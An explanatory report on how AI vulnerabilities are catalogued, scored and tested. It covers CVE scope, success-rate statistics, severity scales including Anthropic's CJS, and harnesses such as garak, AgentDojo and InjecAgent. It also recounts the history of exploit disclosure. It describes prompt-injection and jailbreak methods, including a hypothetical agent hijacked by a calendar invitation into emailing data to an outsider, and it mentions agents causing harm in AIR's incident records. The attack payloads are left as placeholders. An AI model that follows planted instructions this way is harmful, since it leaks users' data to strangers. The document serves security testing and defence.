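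It is less clear how far that wording applies to models. Notes from a CVE Program workshop (2024) say that poor responses from a language model don't get CVE numbers, but that a model that violates a security policy could warrant one. The notes also say that vendors are generally not specific about what their models will refuse to generate, which makes a violation hard to establish.

The CVE Program's AI working group surveyed its members on which cases should get a CVE number, and *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) call the results "surprisingly mixed". A month earlier, a board member had warned that outside organisations might settle the scope if the program did not (*CVE Board Meeting Notes*, 2024). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record the group's view that most issues arise in applications rather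 than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view.

Whether a flaw gets a CVE number depends heavily on the vendor. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses from its CVE policy, and generally doesn't reserve numbers for flaws on its own servers. Microsoft began publishing numbers for critical cloud flaws in June 2024, even where customers have nothing to install. EchoLeak therefore has a CVE number, while a similar flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get one from OpenAI, though another authority could assign one if the flaw was already public. Differences between the two companies' CVE counts would mostly reflect their policies.

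Some CVE numbers cover flaws that look a lot like jailbreaks. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes prompts that got a chatbot to give responses it was supposed to withhold. Under OpenAI's policy, a report like that would go to a separate channel for safety problems.

An authority that does assign a number then has to classify the weakness, which is also awkward. CWE now has four weakness types specific to AI, including CWE-1427, for failing to neutralise input used in a prompt. Its guidance, which CIRCL reproduces, warns that a jailbreak or an indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause. The CWE team says in MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* that it is still difficult to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. Specialists can name the programmer's mistake behind an SQL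 injection, but the term "prompt injection" describes only what the attacker did.

### The case for "flaw"

Cattell and colleagues think CVE's definition leaves out too much, and propose recording "flaws" instead. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. The vendor would state that intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. Other specialists use the word more broadly, for any condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a system's safety, security or use policy, whether or not a model card mentions it.

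A model card matters because AI systems make mistakes even when nothing is wrong with them. A spam filter that misses a few thousand messages out of billions is not flawed, but a simple procedure that gets any message past it is a flaw, because the vendor can't fix it by adding a few examples to the training data. In one of Cattell and colleagues' sample cards, a malware detector misses no more than 10% of malicious files for each large customer. A customer with 1,000 malicious files should expect about 100 misses, and would have grounds for a report if there were 300.

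This approach covers biased ratings and unsafe advice, which CVE leaves out. But it also lets the vendor decide what counts as a flaw, so a company that promises less has fewer flaws. Cattell and colleagues contrast Meta's detailed card for Llama 2 with the sparse one for an early Mistral model, which its maker intended as raw material for other systems. They propose adding widespread uses to the scope, even if the vendor never planned for them, and having an independent panel settle disputes. Without the panel, a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that only it can check.

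Others doubt that a numbered list suits models. After CISA suggested in 2023 that AI engineers track model vulnerabilities with something like CVE, StackAware's *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* called this "a pretty bad recommendation". The podcast argued that CVE already produced a lot of noise, and that systems that give different answers to the same input would produce more. Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli (2024), in *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, take the opposite view and propose a dedicated database, supported by an "AI bill of materials", a structured record of what went into a model.

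AVID's pause on new "vulnerabilities", which Majumdar announced in 2026, postpones the argument over what counts as one. A report can record that somebody tested a system and got a certain result without anyone having to decide whether that result is a vulnerability. But ten reports of the same underlying problem can then become ten separate database entries, with no common name to connect them.

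### Three successes in ten

A report still needs to state how often the attack worked. Suppose one researcher tries a prompt injection 10 times and succeeds 3 times, and another tries it 1,000 times and succeeds 300 times. Both can report a 30% success rate, but the first result is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and the second with about 27% to 33% (Wilson 95% intervals). If a third researcher tests a competing product and succeeds 5 times in 10, the results don't show which product is safer.

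Small tests are even less reliable for checking a repair. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). A vendor who sees no successes in 10 trials can be 95% confident only that the attack's success rate is below about 26%. No successes in 1,000 trials would lower that limit to about 0.3%.

A low success rate may not protect anyone if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot can often make that many attempts, but someone who emails an employee a hundred times may attract attention. The same rate can therefore mean different risks for different attacks.

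Researchers who report the number of trials also have to say what counted as a trial. Most models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At a temperature of zero, 1,000 runs of the same prompt may give nearly identical answers and provide little more information than one run. A result of 300 successes in 1,000 trials could mean that one malicious email works on 30% of attempts, or that 300 of 1,000 different emails work every time. In the second case, an attacker who knew which 300 worked could send only those and succeed every time.

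The model version is also essential, but it is hard to obtain for hosted models. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they are using, and that once the vendor has fixed a problem, nobody outside the company can reproduce it. They recommend storing the samples behind each accepted report and rerunning them periodically, because a later version can reintroduce an old flaw.

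A usable entry for the email attack might therefore record 300 successes in 1,000 trials, with one email tested against 1,000 different user requests. It would also list the test conditions: a named model version on a given date, temperature 1, mail and file tools on, and user confirmation off. The entry should define success as either the agent trying to send the document or the agent actually sending it, because the two definitions give different rates. A filter that stops the outgoing email would change only the second rate.

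### Severity scores for agents

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. The closest one in the widely used version 3.1 is attack complexity, which is rated either low or high. An attack that works every time and one that works on 30% of attempts could get the same score, and two analysts could reasonably disagree about which rating the second should get.

The harm from a prompt injection also depends on what the agent can do. The same hidden sentence might produce a rude summary in one product and a bank transfer in another. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026) argues that a company which treats all prompt injections as equally severe will get so many trivial reports that it misses the dangerous ones. CVSS lets each organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, but the CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) reports that participants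 agreed companies tend to use the published base score unchanged.

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to fill part of this gap. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adds factors about the agent, such as how independently it acts, which tools it controls and whether it keeps memory between sessions. These factors distinguish an agent that can transfer money from one that can only write summaries. The weight given to each factor is a matter of judgement. For example, AIR's records don't show whether more autonomous systems cause more harm.

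A jailbreak that gets a model to give someone instructions for a weapon scores 0 under CVSS 3.1, because it leaves confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. The product's data stays private and unaltered, and the service keeps running.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

An incident in June 2026 involving Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, led to a proposal for scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic later redeployed the model worldwide. It set its classifiers, separate AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests, to block more borderline requests on Fable 5 than on earlier models. Quartz reports that Anthropic concluded the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks and respond to them. Companies and governments therefore had no common terms for a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic is working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google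 and other partners, and has invited researchers to submit jailbreaks.

Anthropic's early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No real gain | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
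| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different ones |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack | The user has to be skilled with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public |

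The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, or if no repair is likely soon.

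Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to find this vulnerability in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that does so today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell. Since the score depends on what other tools can do at the time, a CJS level should be reported with a date, just as a success rate should be reported with a model version.

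A catalogue that prints a working jailbreak prompt could raise the severity score of the flaw it describes. A jailbreak scores 0 for discoverability while one trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the full score on that axis once it is public. By contrast, the CVSS base score for Log4Shell doesn't depend on how many people know how to exploit it.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools makes sense for a single model, but it is harder when a jailbreak works on every leading model. The assessor must decide whether the other jailbroken models count as existing tools. If they do, each vendor could report a small gain even though attackers gained a great deal overall.

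The scale also rates only what someone can do to others by misusing a model, and only in cybersecurity. In the email attack, the stranger learns nothing about hacking, and the agent only forwards a document, as it is allowed to do. The attack would therefore have a capability gain of zero and a level of CJS-0, even if the document was the user's tax return.

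## What makes an attack description executable, and what is it good for?

An attack description is executable when it is complete enough for a program to run the attack and check whether it worked. Most catalogue entries contain far less detail. To repeat a result such as 300 successes in 1,000 trials, other people need both the attack and the test conditions.

### Five levels of detail

Imagine an agent that can read its user's calendar and send email. An outsider sends the user a meeting invitation with instructions in the description field. When the user asks about the day's appointments, the agent reads the invitation and emails the calendar to the outsider. A catalogue could record this hypothetical attack at any of five levels:

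| Level | What the entry would contain | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Agent Goal Hijack" | A method, a product and an attack text |
| Technique | "Indirect prompt injection, followed by misuse of the agent's own tools" | A route into a particular product, and an attack text |
| Procedure | "An outsider sends an invitation with instructions in its description. The user asks for the day's appointments. The agent reads the invitation and emails the calendar to an outside address." | An attack text that works |
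| Proof of concept | The procedure, the product's version and the invitation itself: "Title: Budget review. Description: [payload]" | A safe place to run it and a way to judge the result |
| Packaged test | A mock calendar and mailbox, the user's request, the invitation with [payload] in its description, and a program that looks for the calendar in the sent mail | Access to the agent |

The CVE record for EchoLeak gives little more than a category, "command injection", while AIR's description of the same flaw is close to a procedure. Kumar and colleagues put no new payloads in AIR.

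The packaged test uses the same attack text as the proof of concept, but it also controls the conditions. The tester fills the mock calendar with invented appointments, sends the stolen data to an address the tester controls, and resets everything after each run so one run can't affect the next. A program can then repeat the attack a thousand times without anyone watching.

A packaged test can omit the payload, though. A developer can publish the mock calendar and the success check but leave the description field empty for testers to fill. This option matters in the dispute over how much a catalogue should make public.

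### Metasploit, Atomic Red Team and Nuclei

Specialists in ordinary software security already share attacks and tests in formats that combine text for people with parts for a machine:

| Format | Parts for people | Parts a machine can run | How the tester learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit module | Name, description, references, notes on reliability and side effects | An exploit function, usually with a check function | The check returns a standard result, such as "Safe" or "Vulnerable" |
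| Atomic Red Team test | Name and description | Commands, the tool that runs them, and local details to fill in | The security team looks at whether its defences noticed |
| Nuclei template | Name, author, severity, description, references | Requests to a server, and matchers that examine its replies | The matchers decide whether the problem is present |

Metasploit is a free framework for penetration testers, who break into clients' systems with permission. Users can search for a module by CVE number, according to Rapid7's *Modules*. Metasploit's developers' guide sets a higher standard for a module than for a proof of concept. Developers have to consider how the exploit will behave on a real network, including whether it might crash the target, and rank its reliability on a seven-step scale. The guide also calls for a thorough description, because most users won't read the code.

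A check function can give weak or strong evidence of a vulnerability. Metasploit's *Class* reference reserves "Appears" for indirect signs, such as a version number. "Vulnerable" requires the check to have used the bug and obtained hard evidence, for example by running a command on the target and reading the output. A scanner that only compares version numbers with CVE records can't get beyond "Appears". If nobody outside the company can see a hosted agent's version, testers lack even that evidence and have to run something against the agent to find out whether it is vulnerable.

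Atomic Red Team, from the security company Red Canary, is a collection of small tests, each tied to an ATT&CK technique. Companies use them to find out whether their monitoring detects the techniques marked as covered on their charts. The tests were originally prose documents, but about nine months after the launch, Beyer, Smith and Haag announced in *Introducing the Next Chapter of Atomic Red Team* that they had converted them into structured files. These files specify what a program needs to run a test, including which tool to use (such as the Windows command prompt), which local details to fill in (such as a computer's name) and which commands to run. A program called atomic-operator can select tests by technique number, check that the prerequisites are present and clean up afterwards, but a person still has to see whether the monitoring raised an alarm.

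Templates for the Nuclei scanner are mostly short. An example template in ProjectDiscovery's *Template Structure* looks for a configuration file that a website has exposed by mistake. ProjectDiscovery recommends sharing templates with colleagues so that they can replicate a finding.

### garak, AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *garak* that AVID and OWASP had catalogued AI vulnerabilities, but that no equivalent of Metasploit existed for exploiting them. In their program, also called garak, a generator connects to the model or application, a probe sends prompts meant to cause one kind of failure, and a detector examines the replies. Optional "buffs" reword, translate or encode the prompts.

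One garak probe tests whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, which is dangerous because an attacker could register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. The detector looks up each recommended package in a public registry, but few other failures are so easy to confirm. Some detectors search for phrases that jailbroken models tend to use, which Derczynski and colleagues warn catches only known patterns, and others use trained classifiers. A failure rate from garak therefore depends on the detector's quality as well as on the model.

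The current version of garak has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Tags link the probes to categories from OWASP, AVID and CWE, so a tester can pick a category and run every probe tagged with it.

A model's reply isn't enough to judge an agent. In the calendar attack, the user may receive an accurate list of appointments while the agent sends the calendar to a stranger. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, addressed this by building mock versions of an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel service and a bank. A test runs in three steps:

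1. The program loads invented data, such as emails and appointments, and inserts the attack text at a marked place that an outsider could realistically control.
2. The agent receives the user's request and works on it with mock tools that read and change the data.
3. One function checks whether the agent did what the user wanted. Another checks whether the attacker's goal came about, for instance by looking for a sent email.

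Both checks are ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge, because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

The first version of AgentDojo had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing them within each environment produced 629 security cases (40 × 6 for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking). AgentDojo has since grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 combinations. Testers can also give the agent each attacker goal as if it were a normal user request. If the agent can't complete that request, a failed attack with the same goal is not evidence that the agent is secure.

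*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler design. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to get 1,054 cases. It gives the model a ready-made tool result containing the attacker's instruction, instead of a working mailbox or bank, and checks what the model tries to do next. If the attacker wants data, GPT-4 makes up what the tool would return, and the test checks whether the model sends it on.

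GPT-4 also drafted the cases, and about 30% of its attacker instructions left out details that a tool needed, such as the currency for a sale. An agent would have asked for the missing detail and the attack would have failed, making the agent look more resistant than it was. Zhan and colleagues corrected these instructions by hand. Anyone who generates tests automatically has to watch for the same problem.

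### Runnable attacks for ATLAS

MITRE has been working on runnable versions of ATLAS techniques for several years. In March 2023, MITRE (2023) and Microsoft announced Arsenal, a plug-in that implemented ATLAS techniques in Caldera, MITRE's program for simulating attackers. MITRE acknowledged that Arsenal started with a limited number of attacker profiles, based on what was public at the time.

More recent work by Cunningham and Dotter describes scenarios in which an attacker uses prompt injection against an organisation's language-model chatbot. The supporting code consists of playbooks, which are files that tell a program how to set up and run each scenario. Testers can swap in a different model. As of May 2026, MITRE planned to publish the code alongside ATLAS and add it to Caldera.

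Other people can also label their own tests with ATLAS numbers. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) examines what a hijacked agent can do to its own memory, instructions and settings, and catalogues 23 main types of attack. An attack that deletes the agent's memory file gets one number from ATLAS, for poisoning an agent's memory, and one from ATT&CK, for deleting a file. Readers can therefore look up both the AI side and the operating-system side of each test.

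### Retesting after an update

After a vendor updates a model, anyone with access to it can rerun a packaged test and compare the success rates, which software developers call regression testing. Adam Wilson's *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (2025), a research paper from the security training organisation SANS, applies the idea to agents and chatbots. It covers automated tests that check, during the build stage, whether ATLAS countermeasures reduce the risk of prompt injection.

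A newer model can be easier to attack than an older one. In an old example from NVIDIA, garak tested a small GPT-3 model and ChatGPT with the same attacks, which disguise instructions by encoding them. Only two of the encodings worked on the small model, while ChatGPT was much more susceptible, probably because a model has to be able to decode an instruction before it can follow it. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues also found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task.

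By default, garak collects only five replies to each prompt, so the result for a single prompt can easily miss a flaw that has returned. The total for a whole probe is more informative, since some probes send thousands of prompts.

### Checking a claim at DEF CON

Running an attack also lets a vendor check somebody else's claim. At the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, organisers challenged attendees to find flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports in two days and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money. To succeed, a report had to show that OLMo violated a claim in its model card, which the organisers had deliberately made too ambitious.

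The evidence was a set of prompts and outputs in the format of Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Safety Institute. Participants could write their own code to produce it, but most used a web page that recorded their prompts. The organisers supplied the software and the data format, but participants had to argue that the data revealed a flaw.

Many attendees came from software security, where a single working exploit can be enough. The judges wanted proof of a systematic failure, and their most common reason for rejecting a report was that it gave only one example of a known problem. To keep attendees engaged, the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Attendees could produce jailbreaks in bulk and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single prompts at the end of the first day. One security engineer,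 at first frustrated by the rejections, learned to build systematic demonstrations and earned $2,350.

The software logged every prompt and output, so participants couldn't hide failed attempts. Spot checks also found several reports whose data didn't support their arguments. A screenshot of one successful jailbreak wouldn't have shown the failed attempts or let anyone check the argument against the data.

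Judging whether an attack had succeeded was harder to automate. The judges often had to decide for themselves whether an output was harmful, and McGregor and colleagues compare each decision to a small peer review. They found the automatic scoring tools more confusing than useful. Most of these reports therefore fell between a proof of concept and a packaged test, with well-organised evidence but no reliable automatic check.

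The judges also found that their own setup made jailbreaks easier. When OLMo's safety filter, WildGuard, detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to try again and refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the results would therefore have needed the same filter with the same setting.

One of the organisers argues in *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* that the process would not scale. A report might reveal a gap in a vendor's evaluation or a poorly worded model card, and each vendor would have to sort this out by hand. The organiser proposes a common list of uses and restrictions, each with small standard tests. Vendors could then choose from the list what their models should support.

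### Comparing defences

A fair comparison requires the same attacks under the same conditions. It also has to measure how well the agent does its job, because an agent that never opens an invitation is safe from the calendar attack but can't manage a calendar. AgentDojo therefore reports three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes correctly during one, and the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

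In Debenedetti and colleagues' original tests, attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate detector reduced the rate to 8%. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the environment. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on the same four sets of tasks and judged every run by the same rules.

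Chen and colleagues used their tests to compare defences in the operating system, running four kinds of ordinary work as well as the attacks. File controls that blocked every operation tested also blocked the agent's legitimate updates to its own files, so a test made up only of attacks would have made them look like the best defence. The broadest detectors flagged a substantial part of the agent's normal activity, and the more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. Protected backups restored everything the attacks had damaged, but someone has to know which backup predates the attack.

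### What the tests leave out

A fixed set of attacks can overstate a defence's strength, since developers can build a defence that stops those attacks but fails against others.

A large test set can also cover very few situations. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases because it combines each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker instructions. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with the 12 kinds of agent system, or "attack surfaces", that they use to classify events in AIR, and found cases for only three. Seven of the requests represent enterprise assistants (434 cases), seven represent browser agents (434) and three represent coding agents (186). InjecAgent has no cases for agents' memory stores, add-on skills or systems of several agents working together.

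This limits how people should use InjecAgent, but it doesn't mean Zhan and colleagues built it badly. They set out to test one kind of attack, indirect prompt injection.

The lack of cases without an attacker is a more important gap. The agent acted in 82 of AIR's 92 safety failures, and 77 of those caused actual harm. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for such failures without malicious text, by varying the agent's workload, its permissions, the state of its data and the options for recovery. For the calendar agent, a fully executable test with no payload could create two meetings with the same title, ask the agent to cancel Thursday's, and check that Friday's is still there.

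## Has publishing exploits made ordinary software safer?

Anyone can download a Metasploit module, whether or not they have permission to test a system. Software specialists have argued since the 1990s about whether publishing working exploits does more good than harm. Publicizing a vulnerability seems to make vendors fix it sooner, but attacks also tend to increase afterward. Separate studies examined these two effects, so it is hard to say which is larger.

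### Secrecy and Bugtraq

In the late 1980s, people who found a vulnerability usually told the vendor quietly. CERT, which opened in 1988, collected these reports, verified each one, alerted the vendor, and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) argued in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram* that this gave vendors little reason to hurry, because they could avoid publicity by not producing a fix. Many vulnerabilities went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to publish their findings.

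The private system also worked best for people whom the vendors already knew. During the 1990s, more and more of the people finding vulnerabilities were students, independent consultants, "reformed hackers" and even journalists, according to a column in CSO Magazine (2005). Many of them emailed a company about a vulnerability and never got a reply. They could instead post to mailing lists such as Bugtraq. A post could explain how a vulnerability worked and sometimes included code to exploit it. The vendor, its customers and any attackers on the list all received it at once. This practice became known as full disclosure.

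Publishing also helped hackers find work. Goerzen and Coleman's *Wearing Many Hats* uses archives and dozens of interviews to trace how 1990s hackers became security professionals. Publishing vulnerabilities openly was one way to show that they were skilled and trustworthy. They also courted journalists, staged publicity stunts, and adopted the labels "white hat", "gray hat" and "black hat" to indicate how willing someone was to work outside the law. Some released sensational attack tools and publicly criticised Microsoft, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Security by Spectacle* describes. Coleman and Goerzen credit these hackers with shaming vendors into patching their products and with helping to develop disclosure rules and bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws).

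Full disclosure helped create a workforce that now finds vulnerabilities for a living. This suggests a benefit that comparing attacks before and after a single publication would not capture. Full disclosure also gave people a reason to publish more than users needed. Schneier complained about companies that published vulnerabilities to promote their own products, though he added that a selfish motive didn't make the information bad.

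### "Information anarchy"

In 2001 a series of worms, programs that copy themselves between computers, made the argument public. One of them, Code Red, spread through a vulnerability in Microsoft's web server that eEye Digital Security had found. eEye told Microsoft in May and waited for the patch on 18 June before publishing. Critics still accused it of giving away too much detail, according to PCWorld's *Motives of Code Red Bug Hunters Questioned*.

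That October, in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001), the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, condemned the practice of publishing exploits. He named five recent worms, each of which had exploited vulnerabilities for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases even the same file names and identical code.

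Culp then answered the usual arguments for publishing exploits. Supporters said that exploits helped administrators protect their networks, but an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Supporters also said that exploits pushed users to act, but some of the patches had been available for as much as a year when the worms struck, and few people had installed them. In response to the argument that exploits put pressure on vendors, Culp warned that vendors would become less open if every vulnerability they discussed led to an attack.

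Culp's essay asked researchers to wait for the patch and then publish which products were affected, how much damage an attacker could do, and how users could protect themselves. A CVE record contains roughly this information. He also accepted tools for testing whether a system was vulnerable, provided they did no damage and only a legitimate administrator could use them. The headline of The Register's report on the essay, *MS says stop discussing hack exploits* (2001), made it sound like a call for silence.

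Critics thought Microsoft was blaming others for its own mistakes. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* remarked that the company had a response centre but no "prevention center". Culp had compared full disclosure to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there really was a fire. A researcher who publishes a vulnerability may not be the first to find it, and attackers had sometimes known about one for months or years before the vendor did.

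Schneier also explained why a description alone might not be enough. The vendor can deny that a vulnerability exists if the researcher is vague, or call it theoretical if the researcher gives details without code. Niels Ferguson, for example, found a flaw in an Intel system for encrypting digital video but withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical, and possible buyers had to trust either Ferguson or Intel. Schneier added that demonstration code is the only way to verify that a patch works. This is also the main argument for packaged tests of AI agents.

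Despite the tone of their dispute, the two men agreed that researchers should tell the vendor first and that nobody should hand out attack tools a novice could use. Schneier called handing out such tools irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing vulnerabilities in critical systems, such as air traffic control, if they were hard to fix and an attack could do serious harm. The two mainly disagreed about demonstration code that takes some skill to turn into an attack. Schneier admitted that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable code was unclear. For example, L0phtCrack began as a hacker's tool for breaking weak passwords, and a later version was on sale to administrators for finding weak passwords on their own networks.

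### Disclosure with a deadline

The two sides gradually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed period. In 2001 CERT gave vendors 45 days, and Microsoft proposed 30 days of secrecy. A deadline keeps pressure on the vendor because the details will come out anyway. If the vendor meets the deadline, users can get a patch before attackers learn how the vulnerability works.

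A disclosure deadline leaves open how much to publish when it expires. In January 2003 the Slammer worm spread widely across the internet. David Litchfield, who had discovered the vulnerability it used, concluded that the worm's author had started from proof-of-concept code that Litchfield had published. OODA Loop's *Expert Weighs Code Release in Wake of Slammer Worm* reports that he began to question whether he should publish such code again. SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, stopped listing exploit code the same month. Other people continued to publish exploits, and the CVE record for Log4Shell still links to working ones. Vendors and researchers now argue over similar rules for AI systems.

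### When publication reduces harm

Schneier proposed judging disclosure by a vulnerability's "window of exposure". The danger from a vulnerability rises as more people learn about it, jumps when somebody writes an easy exploit, and falls after a patch, though never to zero. On a graph of this danger over time, the total harm is the area under the curve.

The simplest version of this graph is a rectangle, with a constant attack rate *a* that lasts for *T* weeks until a fix. Let a₀ and T₀ be the values if the vulnerability stays secret, and a₁ and T₁ the values if somebody publishes it. Publication reduces harm when

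a₁ × T₁ < a₀ × T₀

Suppose a few attackers already know about a secret vulnerability and carry out 1 attack a week, and the vendor takes 40 weeks to fix it. Secrecy then leads to 40 attacks. If publication raises the rate to 5 attacks a week but gets the fix out in 6 weeks, there are only 30. Publication reduces the total number of attacks only if it shortens the wait for a fix by a larger factor than it raises the attack rate. Here the wait is about 6.7 times shorter and the attack rate is 5 times higher. These numbers are invented, and if the fix took 10 weeks instead of 6, publication would lead to 50 attacks, more than secrecy.

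A deadline can do better than either policy. If the threat of publication gets a fix in 6 weeks, the details can stay secret until then and the total is 1 × 6 = 6 attacks. But a vendor will only take the deadline seriously if researchers sometimes publish when one passes without a fix.

The formula also counts attacks only until the fix comes out, but many users take weeks or months to install it. Suppose everyone takes 10 weeks. With publication, 5 attacks a week for 16 weeks makes 80. With secrecy, 1 attack a week for 50 weeks makes 50, so secrecy now looks better. But attackers can study the patch to find out where the vulnerability was. If the rate under secrecy jumps to 5 a week as soon as the patch appears, the total is 1 × 40 + 5 × 10 = 90, and publication is better again. The result therefore depends heavily on how easily attackers can learn from a patch.

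The formula also omits factors that are harder to quantify. Attacks range in severity from a failed attempt to a worm that shuts down a hospital. Some users who know about a vulnerability can protect themselves before a fix exists by switching off the affected feature. Publication also affects other vulnerabilities, because other developers learn from the mistake and vendors may take more care with their next product. Applying the formula to AI agents raises further problems, starting with what counts as a fix.

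### Measuring patches and attacks

There is some evidence that disclosure speeds up patching. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises a 2005 study by Arora and other colleagues, which found that vendors released patches sooner when disclosure came early, and sooner still when CERT made the disclosure. Telang and Wattal found that software companies lost market value when vulnerabilities in their products were disclosed, which helps to explain why publicity leads to faster patches. A theoretical analysis from 2004 concluded that a well-chosen disclosure deadline could push vendors to deliver a patch on time, and that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy.

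Eric Rescorla was more sceptical, arguing in 2004 that finding vulnerabilities did little to improve the overall quality of software, so the benefits of disclosing them didn't outweigh the drawbacks. He had earlier found that many users were still unprotected weeks after they could have learned of a vulnerability.

To measure the effect on attacks, Arora and colleagues used data from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, where nearly all incoming traffic is suspicious. They recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and counted attempts to exploit each of 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a database of CVE entries. The number of these vulnerabilities that were still secret fell from 38 in the first period to 5 in the last, so the researchers could compare attacks before and after publication.

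They estimated the effects in more than one way. One method compared the change in attacks on one group of vulnerabilities with the change in another group over the same time. The printed table for this method seems to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published but unpatched vulnerabilities fell from 2.24 to 0.28 per computer per day, but the table shows a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign makes a large difference:

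| Method | Effect of publishing a secret vulnerability | Effect of patching a published one |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of groups, as printed | +0.74 | −0.48 |
| Comparison of groups, with the sign corrected | About +0.25 | About 0 |
| Regression that compares each vulnerability with itself | +0.11 | +0.17 |

*Change in attacks per computer per day.*

Publication increases attacks in all three rows, but the corrected +0.25 is well within the margin of error. The direction of a patch's effect varies between rows. In a further analysis that accounted for the passage of time, attacks jumped when a vulnerability became public without a patch, then gradually declined. Releasing a patch sharply reduced attacks if the vulnerability was already public, but caused a spike if it had been secret.

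That spike matters for the formula because it suggests that attackers do learn from patches. Another result supports this. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a vulnerability was published without a patch, and 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora and colleagues think the patches helped attackers build their tools. But vendors may also have been quicker to patch the vulnerabilities that attackers found most attractive, which would produce the same pattern.

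These results are based on few cases, since only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks. Honeypots also miss attackers who target a particular company, and an empty decoy may attract different attacks from a working server. The study modestly supports the view that publication increases attacks, but its estimates are too uncertain to use in the formula.

### Does exploit code cause attacks?

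Arora and colleagues tried to measure the effect of publishing an exploit separately from the effect of publishing the vulnerability. They found no significant relationship between available exploit code and the number of attacks, but this result can't show that exploit code is harmless. Their estimate was a decrease of about 5 on the scale of their statistical model, with a standard error of more than 9, so the true effect could be a large decrease or a large increase. They also counted written explanations as exploit code, even when nobody had published a program.

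More recent observations often link published code to attacks. The security company Trustwave ran honeypots in six countries for six months and collected data from more than 38,000 internet addresses. It saw attackers exploiting one prominent vulnerability six days after a proof of concept appeared online, according to SC Media. A company deciding what to patch first can reasonably treat published code as a warning, whatever the reason for the link.

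But published exploits could predict attacks without causing them. Researchers and attackers both tend to choose widely used products with serious vulnerabilities, so exploits and attacks would tend to appear together even if no attacker ever read a researcher's code. To isolate the effect of the code, researchers would have to publish exploits for only some of a group of similar vulnerabilities, preferably chosen at random, and compare the attacks that followed.

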